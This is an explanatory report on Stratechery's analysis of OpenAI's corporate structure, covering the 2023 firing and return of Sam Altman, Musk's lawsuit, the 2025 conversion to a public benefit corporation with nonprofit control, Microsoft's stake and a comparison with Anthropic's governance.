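# Ben Thompson's Stratechery on OpenAI's For-Profit Restructuring and Elon Musk's Lawsuit

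## OpenAI's corporate structure and Stratechery's coverage of it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since October 2025 its business has been a for-profit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The original charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. The long dispute over this arrangement is about who controls OpenAI and who may profit from it. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit has governed the for-profit side from the start. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, sued over what he called a betrayal of the founding mission and lost before a jury in May 2026. Former employees and other critics wanted the nonprofit to keep more power than OpenAI first planned to leave it.

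Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, thinks a nonprofit was the wrong form for OpenAI from the start. He made the case in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, in November 2023, the weekend after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the board was doing the job its charter gave it, and that a structure which allowed this made OpenAI an unstable business partner. The lack of a profit motive also worried him. He wrote that answering to shareholders "holds the more messianic impulses in check", and that he was "more nervous than relieved" that Altman had no equity in OpenAI.

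Thompson started Stratechery in 2013 and has written it full time since 2014. Before that he worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the developer of WordPress.com, and interned at Apple. *About* describes his subject as the strategy and business side of technology and media, and technology's effect on society. He holds no individual stocks in companies he covers, does no consulting, and earns his living mostly from subscriptions. He discloses his past employment at Microsoft, which is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

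Thompson usually asks what a company sells, who pays for it, what its suppliers and rivals can do to it, and whether the people in charge gain when the business does. In the 2023 article he called business analysis "Stratechery's core competency", and so ranked the philosophical worry about unchecked power over AI below the commercial problem. He does not try to settle points of charity law or work on AI safety, and he has placed himself "in opposition to AI doomers and the call for regulation". Stratechery is therefore a good source on whether investors, staff and partners would accept a given structure, but not on whether OpenAI's directors broke a legal duty.

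### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders or other owners, and it became a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general enforce that duty, in OpenAI's case those of Delaware, where it incorporated, and California, where almost all its charitable assets are. On the Chicago Booth Review podcast episode *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA, thought an attorney general could remove directors who strayed from the purpose and appoint others. But she agreed with her hosts that the personal penalties were ineffective, since directors usually carry insurance.

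Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the founding statement of December 11, 2015, in which OpenAI undertook to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Thompson traced how this wording changed in the charity's annual tax filings. The first, in 2016, included a commitment to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That commitment was gone by 2018, and by 2021 the goal had changed from advancing digital intelligence to building "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

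Altman and Chan Loui gave different explanations for why OpenAI began as a charity. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, in March 2025, Altman told Thompson that the founders expected to run a research lab and publish papers, and had no product or business model in mind. Chan Loui emphasized that being a charity helped with recruitment. She repeated an account that co-founder Greg Brockman made offers to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The two explanations can both be true, but neither took into account how much the research would cost.

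Backers had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, but it had received only $133 million by 2021. In 2017 the charity was already spending about $7.9 million on computing, a quarter of its functional expenses, and the systems that impressed people most used the most computing. According to Thompson, Musk stopped paying for OpenAI's operations when he left. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers in the coming years. A charity has no shares, so it cannot raise that sort of money by selling them.

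OpenAI put a company that could take investors under its nonprofit. The nonprofit controlled a general partner, which ran a partnership called OpenAI LP, in which staff and early investors held interests. Later in 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion for a non-voting minority stake in another entity, OpenAI Global, LLC. Together, these entities made up the "capped-profit" company. Microsoft's investment passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, but still did not give it a seat on the nonprofit's board.

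Thompson describes OpenAI as trading intellectual property for credits on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI gave Microsoft a perpetual license to its source code and trained models, but the license did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

OpenAI put the nonprofit's authority in writing. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The documents opened with a large purple warning box.

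Under the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, which Thompson quoted in 2023, the company's duties to the nonprofit's mission and to its charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The same clause provided that the company might never make a profit and could put all of its cash flow into research without owing its members anything. Ordinary shareholders can complain when directors spend money on something other than making more of it, but these investors had signed away most of that right. The agreement could not, however, stop investors from refusing to put in more money or employees from leaving.

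OpenAI had around 100 employees when it designed this structure in 2019, and it said it would focus on developing technology rather than commercial products. ChatGPT came out three and a half years later. By November 2023, Thompson noted, it had more than 100 million weekly users and over $1 billion in revenue, and the same rules now governed a large consumer business.

### The profit cap

The cap limited what an investor could take out to a multiple of the money invested. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. If the share came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

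People doubted from the beginning that the cap was much of a limit. TechCrunch used the same $10 million illustration in March 2019 and reported worries that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. Luigi Zingales, a host of the Chicago Booth Review podcast, called the permitted return "almost infinite". OpenAI answered that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff, and that the nonprofit would own the excess. That answer is coherent, but it means the cap would send money to the nonprofit only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable ventures ever. Chan Loui recalled thinking, when she first heard of the cap, that the nonprofit would never receive any money. In April 2025 she put the nonprofit's holdings at about $30 million, when investors valued the business at $300 billion.

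OpenAI also had no single cap. It negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds, but the terms may have become more generous instead. A web post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, collects 2023 reports from The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change the post says OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years, and the amount investors can receive before the nonprofit starts to collect keeps rising.

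### What a public benefit corporation is

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shares. Unlike a charity, it is owned by its shareholders, and their earnings are not capped as they are in a capped-profit company. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the company's stated public purpose, a duty that directors of an ordinary corporation don't have.

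People disagree about how strong that duty is. OpenAI describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider everyone with an interest in the company. Chan Loui described the Delaware version as permission to consider something besides shareholder profit, and when her hosts asked what such an aspiration amounts to, she said, "It's good PR." Not For Private Gain, an open letter against the restructuring, objected that a PBC's directors would have no fiduciary duty to put the charitable mission above investors' interests, although the capped-profit company's operating agreement had required this.

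Suppose extra safety testing would delay a product by six months and cost $1 billion in sales. Under the 2019 agreement, the company had to accept the delay if the mission called for it, and investors had agreed in advance to bear the loss. An ordinary corporation's directors could also choose to wait, but they would have to defend the choice as good for shareholders in the long run. A PBC's directors could choose either course and say they had balanced the mission against profit. The critics are right that a PBC is a weaker commitment than the contract it replaced, though it gives directors more protection than an ordinary corporation would. Much depends in practice on who picks the directors, which is why nonprofit control became the main dispute in the restructuring.

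### Thompson's pieces on OpenAI, by date

Stratechery's weekly Articles are free. Its Updates, published several times a week, are for subscribers, and everyone else sees only a headline and a one-sentence summary. The summary is enough to show Thompson's position on a given date but omits nearly all of his reasoning. Only some interviews are free. Thompson made the 2025 interviews with Altman free because he treats OpenAI like a public company, and the full 2026 interview with Brockman, now OpenAI's president, is also free.

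The pieces that bear most on OpenAI's structure are these:

- December 2015: an Update on OpenAI's founding. Thompson reprinted a passage in 2023, so part of it is public. He suspected that the nonprofit form had more to do with attracting idealistic researchers than with altruism.
- November 2023: *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, an Article, public in full. A follow-up Update went to subscribers.
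- March 2024: an Update on Musk's first lawsuit. Thompson expected Musk to lose for want of a contract that OpenAI could have breached, but thought the case showed how far the company had moved from its nonprofit origins.
- January 2025: an Update on Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. The summary, on the topic page Stratechery's *OpenAI*, is that Stargate and a revised deal with Microsoft ended "the relevant portion of their partnership".
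- February 2025: an Update that dealt partly with Musk's bid for OpenAI. The public summary of that part is "Musk messes with OpenAI".
- March 2025: the interview with Altman, public in full. Altman had appeared once before, in February 2023, alongside Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.
- May 2025, in the week of May 12: an Update on the restructuring and Microsoft's rights. In the summary, which also appears in the yearly archive Stratechery (2025), OpenAI is "tying up all its loose ends" so that it can become the user interface for AI.
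- October 2025: Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, public in full and mostly about infrastructure and products.
- April 28, 2026: an interview with Altman and Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, which Thompson published in the week OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft was in the news.
- June 4, 2026: an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Thompson, in *AI*, his index of pieces on the subject, lists the relationship with OpenAI among its topics.
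- Later in 2026: Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which appeared the day after OpenAI announced its Astra model.

Altman or Brockman does most of the talking in the interviews, so readers have to infer Thompson's own view from how he frames a question or pushes back on an answer.

Andrew Sharp, who hosts the podcast Sharp Tech with Thompson, writes some of what appears under the Stratechery name. He also writes Sharp Text, a separate publication in the Stratechery Plus subscription bundle, and its arguments are his own. Thompson's and Sharp's writing is easiest to confuse in the bundle's free weekly email, where each signs his own paragraphs. In one October 2025 issue, Thompson wrote the item on OpenAI's platform strategy and Sharp wrote the one on the Altman interview.

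Sharp is sometimes the only public source for what a paid Update contained. In January 2025 Sharp reported that Thompson had attributed the strain between Microsoft and OpenAI to their "misaligned goals and expectations". This is more detailed than the one-sentence summary, but it is a colleague's paraphrase. The podcast, Sharp Tech, is also a joint product. Its notes for an episode on Musk's 2024 suit give the same forecast as Thompson's Update, that the case would probably fail, and add that some of Musk's concerns about OpenAI remained relevant.

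## Thompson's argument that a nonprofit was the wrong form

### The firing and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors who fired him were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, got little notice.

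Talks about bringing Altman back failed over the weekend, and on Sunday the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft. Thompson published his article the next day, when it still looked like they would.

It lasted about two days. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that by mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed too, and wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, noted that Nadella had admitted on television that Altman and Brockman were not yet officially Microsoft employees.

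By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board. Altman also faced an internal investigation. The investigators concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

### The argument, step by step

Many people in the technology industry were shocked that a board would destroy so much value. Thompson replied in Stratechery that OpenAI's directors were responsible for its mission, not for protecting value on behalf of shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company are. If they believed that Altman and his allies were not building AI that benefits humanity, they had the power to fire him, and they did. Thompson supported this with the founding announcement's line about financial return, which he wrongly attributed to OpenAI's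 charter. The error barely weakens his argument, because the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit more plainly.

Directors like these were a risk to Microsoft as a business partner. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into products from Windows and Office to its Dynamics business software. It was building data centers to suit OpenAI and had just released a chip tuned to run OpenAI's models. Yet OpenAI's directors had no duty to care about Microsoft as an investor or a source of revenue. Thompson wrote that committing so much to an organization like this "now seems absurd". He had long admired Nadella, and he admitted that his analysis of the partnership had been "lacking".

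Thompson then reversed the argument, because Microsoft seemed to have come out ahead. OpenAI had ruled out an ordinary venture capital deal and had instead licensed its technology to Microsoft in exchange for computing. When the directors fired Altman, Microsoft already had that license and could now hire the people who knew how to use the technology. Thompson credited the directors with an "admirable willingness" to act on their convictions, but thought that despite their legal authority they had no leverage, because OpenAI lacked a for-profit company's capital.

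Thompson concluded that the nonprofit structure had defeated its own purpose, because a charity set up to develop AI safely had handed its work, and probably soon much of its staff, to one of the largest for-profit companies in the world. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers intended, and Thompson applied the word to OpenAI's corporate structure. He argued that nobody can write rules that cover every situation, and that self-interest has long been "the best way to align individuals and companies". He dismissed the idea that any form other than the for-profit corporation suits a company as a myth. In the article's one-sentence summary, he called the weekend "the ultimate failure case" of a company that should have been for-profit. Gruber similarly called OpenAI's structure "a ticking time bomb".

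The steps about Microsoft are much stronger than the conclusion about self-interest. Thompson showed how a board with full legal control could lose to a supplier that held the computers and the license, but not that people pursuing profit would have served OpenAI's mission better. Self-interest leads people to pursue whatever makes money, and OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to be free from the need to make money so they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They may have been wrong to expect a conflict between profit and that goal, but Thompson offered no reason to think so.

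### Thompson's earlier doubts

Thompson had distrusted the nonprofit form since OpenAI's launch. In December 2015 he wrote in Stratechery that the initiative was "best understood through the lens of business". Google and Facebook had far more data than anyone else, and he thought this threatened Tesla, which Musk ran, and Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. A research lab that shared its work would help both. It could not offer researchers the best data, but it could offer a mission that might help idealists "sleep better at night". He sarcastically called the possible benefit to Tesla and Y Combinator "a happy coincidence". He and James Allworth asked on their podcast, Exponent, whether the mission was just a "strategy credit", Thompson's term for a choice that makes a company look good and requires little sacrifice.

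By 2023 the choice of a nonprofit was causing OpenAI considerable trouble. If the nonprofit form attracted idealists, some of them were still there when ChatGPT turned the lab into a consumer business. Thompson relied on reporting in The Atlantic that ChatGPT had widened a split between staff who wanted to commercialize quickly and staff who feared that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Altman had called the factions "tribes" as early as 2019.

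Thompson's unease about Altman's lack of equity was more recent. He had expressed it in a paragraph that he cut from an article on OpenAI's developer conference earlier that November, and he regretted the cut. But he had worried about the wrong people, because the directors who then fired Altman were just as free of the need to make money. He still worried about Altman, though. Microsoft was the only place with both access to OpenAI's technology and almost unlimited money to exploit it, and Altman's willingness to go there made Thompson more inclined to think that Altman mainly wanted power over AI.

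### Altman's and Brockman's replies

In a March 2025 Stratechery interview, Thompson asked Altman whether the nonprofit had become "kind of like a millstone around the company's neck" and whether he would do it differently if he could start again. "Of course we would have set it up differently," Altman said, but he added that the founders had not known then what they knew now, and that people at the forefront make "a lot of dumb mistakes".

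This is a real concession from Altman, who helped choose the form. It was also convenient, since OpenAI was then trying to replace its structure and had every reason to describe the old one as an accident. But Altman conceded less than Thompson had claimed. He said only that the founders would have chosen differently had they known they were starting a company. He did not say that a charity could not pursue the mission, which he called "completely consistent" throughout.

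The same interview contains some evidence on whether people at OpenAI lacked ordinary commercial instincts. Thompson told Altman that advertising was an obvious business for ChatGPT, that OpenAI was already late to it, and that the biggest hurdle was how far it departed from what the staff had signed up for. Altman preferred subscriptions and said, "I kind of just don't like ads that much." OpenAI has since started selling ads, and Thompson wrote in Stratechery that they "are working". That fits his picture of an organization slow to pursue revenue it could easily have had. But he also told Altman that Mark Zuckerberg had not liked ads much either, and Facebook was always a for-profit company, so Altman's reluctance may not have come from OpenAI's nonprofit form.

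Brockman gave a different answer in September 2026, almost a year after OpenAI completed its restructuring. He told Stratechery that Altman had proposed the nonprofit and that starting that way "made perfect sense". He argued that no existing corporate form fits what OpenAI is trying to do, so it has kept innovating on its structure around a mission that "is invariant". Thompson replied, "Yeah, innovate is one way to put it," and asked whether Brockman, reasoning from first principles, would now build it differently. Brockman said he could see no other way OpenAI would have reached its present position.

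Brockman's defense is hard to test. OpenAI's mission is broad enough to fit a charity, a capped-profit company and a PBC, so the fact that the mission stayed the same does not show which structure served it best. OpenAI's success does not show this either, since the company could have succeeded because of its structure or in spite of it.

When Thompson asked what had happened in November 2023, Brockman hardly mentioned the structure. He blamed "interpersonal tensions" and said OpenAI's leaders should have had the hard conversations sooner. Thompson asked whether ChatGPT's unexpected success had caused the tensions. Brockman saw no "direct causal link", but said that as the technology advanced everyone felt "the weight of the world on them". He also admitted that OpenAI had carried "a lot of management debt", and said it had since matured.

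Brockman was a party to the dispute, and an account of poor communication suits a company president better than one of a divided institution. His account also conflicts with the one in The Atlantic, whose sources were current and former employees. But even if he is right about the cause, Thompson's point about the structure still holds. Executives fall out at all kinds of companies, but at OpenAI four people with no duty to investors could remove the chief executive over a falling-out, and neither investors nor employees could vote to reverse it.

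### Where the forecasts failed

Most of what Thompson predicted that Monday did not happen. He thought a good part of OpenAI's talent would go to Microsoft, and that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". He expected the staff who stayed to form a single, cautious faction under Shear. He also thought OpenAI had become less likely to join the five biggest technology companies. By the time he interviewed Brockman, ChatGPT had about a billion users. In June 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella described OpenAI as a company that might go public and be worth a trillion dollars.

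Microsoft did not stay in control either. In that interview Thompson asked Nadella whether Microsoft had been "lulled to sleep" by relying too much on OpenAI. Nadella replied that there was now much more competition and that he was glad Microsoft had made the bet. By then Microsoft was releasing models it had trained from scratch. Thompson's warning about dependence has therefore proved more accurate than his forecast that Microsoft had escaped it. In May 2024 he had also asked Nadella in Stratechery whether customers worried that Microsoft did not control its key supplier, and Nadella compared OpenAI to Intel in the heyday of the PC.

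The claim that the board had no leverage proved correct almost at once, though not quite for the reasons Thompson gave. He had stressed the license and the computing, but a threat by nearly the whole staff to leave forced the directors out, and Microsoft's job offer made that threat believable. On the day Altman returned, Gruber (2023) wrote that the board had been wrong to think it controlled OpenAI.

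### A failed nonprofit or a failed hybrid

It is less clear that the nonprofit form was to blame. Thompson allowed that the board might have fired Altman for good cause. He endorsed a column by the journalist Eric Newcomer, who urged people to take the directors' loss of trust seriously, and said he was wary of a story that fitted his own views so well. Toner gave more evidence for that explanation in May 2024, when she said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about ChatGPT's release, and had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Directors of an ordinary corporation who believed this about their chief executive might well have fired him too.

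The board also handled the firing badly. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the directors moved fast because they expected Altman to fight back with enormous resources, and that in their haste they failed to plan for what would follow. They gave employees almost no explanation. If they had laid out their evidence on the first day, they might have kept enough of the staff to survive. Thompson seems to have partly agreed, since the summary of his next Update refers to "the problematic board".

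A more competent board would still have faced employees with the same incentives. Employees held stakes in the capped-profit company, and the firing put at risk a pending share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Some of those who signed the letter surely acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence, but they also stood to lose a great deal of money. In an ordinary startup, people with that much at stake usually hold votes, and the shareholders can replace the directors. At OpenAI, only the directors had votes, and they held no stakes in the company, so employees could only put pressure on them by threatening to leave.

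That is a fault in the hybrid, because a charity with no investors and no staff equity could have replaced its director without putting anyone's fortune at risk. Thompson reasonably answers that such a charity could not have paid for the computing. OpenAI had tried relying on donations, and they had fallen far short. So the crisis supports a narrower claim than his: a nonprofit that wants to build the most advanced AI has to bring in investors and well-paid staff, who can then overpower it. It doesn't show that every company should be for-profit, or that rules about a mission are useless when the people with money at stake accept them.

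### What has happened to Anthropic

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, is the best available comparison. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so it can sell shares, but it has tied its board to a mission. OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger during the crisis weekend, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned them down. Thompson wrote the next day that Anthropic looked "increasingly tenuous as a standalone entity". He thought Anthropic made sense as part of Amazon's cloud business, because AI was so expensive that it would mainly benefit the biggest companies.

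Instead, Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to burn billions over the next few years. Thompson now calls the core business "very profitable" in Stratechery, though he warns that competition may erode the profits and that investors face "endless dilution".

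Anthropic's fundraising supports Thompson's argument. The company could raise money because it had shares to sell, and it did not have to give one partner a license to everything it made. Its founders also have the financial stake that Thompson wanted Altman to have, although they have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

The way Anthropic divides control fits Thompson's theory less well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect most of the board, and public shareholders would have little say. Thompson had found it absurd that Microsoft committed so much to a company it could not hold to account, yet investors have put $141 billion into Anthropic, whose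 founders and trustees they cannot outvote.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If trustees tried to remove a popular chief executive, the staff could stop them lawfully, without threatening a walkout as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. This makes Anthropic a steadier partner, which was Thompson's main concern. It also makes the trust a weaker check, since the trust can't prevail when founders and staff agree but are wrong.

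Nobody has yet seen the arrangement under strain. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay an example of what the PBC form is meant to prevent. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. Self-interest aligned everyone involved in that sale, as Thompson says it does, and left the directors no room to consider the public. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

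Thompson's recent writing on Anthropic is in tension with his 2023 view that answering to shareholders restrains a sense of mission. In June 2026 he argued in Stratechery that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business and even challenge the U.S. government". In that week's Stratechery email he added that everything Anthropic does looks self-serving from outside, while the company grows more convinced that its motives are pure. If he is right, having investors has not made Anthropic's leaders less certain of their mission, and that certainty has made them more aggressive in business.

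## The restructuring: raising capital and keeping nonprofit control

By the end of 2024, OpenAI's leaders agreed with part of Thompson's view. They no longer believed they could raise enough money through a company run by a nonprofit, with capped returns for investors. On December 27, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares, at a value set by independent advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

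The nonprofit would have had plenty of money but no special power over how OpenAI built or released AI. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He wanted to know how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and he worried that a rich nonprofit focused on charitable work would give the PBC room to become a "normal company".

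### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

OpenAI's argument for restructuring started from the cost of computing. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. In May 2025 Altman told employees that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. OpenAI wrote that investors were willing but, "at this scale of capital, need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". By this reasoning, if OpenAI could not pay for the computing, other companies would build AGI, and the protections for the public in OpenAI's own charter would hardly matter.

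Ordinary shares would remove the cap on investors' returns and let investors profit from AGI. Fortune (2024) noted that under the old terms they would have earned nothing from AGI itself, because of how OpenAI planned to license it, and expected that exclusion to end.

Some of OpenAI's funding also depended on the change. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led the next round in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. It could cut that round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

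Zvi Mowshowitz, who had followed the restructuring on his blog, was not impressed by these conditions. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), he asked why anyone who had bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would want a refund from a company now worth $500 billion. A reader commented that people who had invested since Altman's firing did so on the understanding that OpenAI would become some sort of normal company. If so, the $500 billion valuation already reflected the expected conversion, and it isn't evidence that investors would have stayed without one.

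Mowshowitz's other objection is harder to answer. He accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but saw no reason to lift the caps on earlier investments. OpenAI could have kept those caps and sold uncapped shares only to new investors. It wanted a simpler structure, but that is a fair reason to convert everyone's claims into shares only if the nonprofit got a fair price for what it gave up.

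Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, doubted that the old structure was much of an obstacle. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), he said he had seen no evidence of a backlog of investment waiting for the restructuring, but admitted he lacked the information to settle the question. The SoftBank condition suggests that he underestimated the pressure, though SoftBank, too, would have been buying at well below the later price.

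### Stargate and Microsoft

OpenAI's need for computing had also outgrown what Microsoft alone would supply. On January 21, 2025, it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and others that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. It revised its Microsoft contract at the same time. Thompson wrote in his public Stratechery summary that the two announcements ended the part of the partnership that mattered.

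Microsoft (2025), by contrast, called Stargate "complementary" to the partnership and listed what would continue through 2030: its rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, the revenue sharing, and the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. Thompson's reading was too strong as a description of the contract. It makes more sense if the relevant portion was computing, which he had identified in 2023 as a source of Microsoft's leverage. His reading was a good forecast, because Microsoft gave up most of its remaining exclusivity over the next fifteen months.

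### The May 2025 reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) dropped the idea of making the nonprofit an ordinary shareholder. Instead, the nonprofit would control the PBC and own a large stake in it. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI had published any plan. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal.

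OpenAI's managers may have had their own reasons to keep nonprofit control, since Musk was suing and had bid for the company. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights, which could help the company fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer co-wrote, cites that report and warns that such rights could protect directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft while doing little for the mission.

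The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. Altman explained that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but did not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This is an odd argument for the nonprofit to accept. If competition keeps profits low, investors will rarely reach their caps, so removing them costs the nonprofit little and gives investors little. Investors would only care if they thought profits might get high enough to reach the caps.

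In Stratechery that month, Thompson treated the restructuring as routine business, with OpenAI clearing away obstacles before it tried to become the main way people use AI. In October he settled on a comparison with Windows, because OpenAI wanted to control both the hardware suppliers below it and the software developers above it. When he interviewed Altman that week, he asked who would pay for infrastructure deals worth about a trillion dollars. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," Altman said, but he added that OpenAI was working on ways to finance construction before the revenue arrived. Thompson did not ask about the restructuring, which was three weeks from completion. His only question about Microsoft was whether it still had a role in the API business, and Altman did not mention Microsoft in his answer.

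### The October 2025 terms

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The table, based mainly on Not For Private Gain, compares the new structure with the old one and the first plan.

| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit manages the business | Nonprofit is a minority shareholder | Foundation appoints the PBC's directors |
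| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's share | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Nonprofit governs it | No special right | No special right beyond the safety powers |

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025), which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, the Foundation's 26 percent was worth $130 billion. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent, worth $235 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would value the company at over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not published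 how many shares the Foundation would get.

Mowshowitz suspected that Microsoft had taken some of the charity's share, but the figures are no evidence of this. He assumed that Microsoft's earlier stake of 32.5 percent, which OpenAI had mentioned, excluded the nonprofit's interest. In that case, giving the Foundation 26 percent should have cut Microsoft's stake to about 24 percent. But OpenAI said the 32.5 percent excluded recent funding rounds. New investors who bought about 17 percent of the company would have diluted Microsoft's stake from 32.5 to 27 percent.

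The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general could then go to court, but has no automatic veto.

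Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support it. At the October 2025 stakes, other shareholders couldn't reach that threshold without Microsoft. This protection will weaken as the Foundation sells shares to pay for its charitable work or new investors dilute its stake.

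The PBC's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, attends PBC board meetings but has no vote. The other seven Foundation directors, including Altman, sat on both boards when the deal closed. OpenAI had a year from then to make one of those seven a director of the Foundation only.

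### Microsoft's contracts and the end of the AGI clause

Under the old AGI clause, OpenAI's board alone could declare that it had reached AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing later ones. It faced the same risk if the technology became profitable enough. The clause gave the nonprofit's directors leverage over Microsoft, a supplier that otherwise held most of the power, and in principle let them keep AGI out of commercial control.

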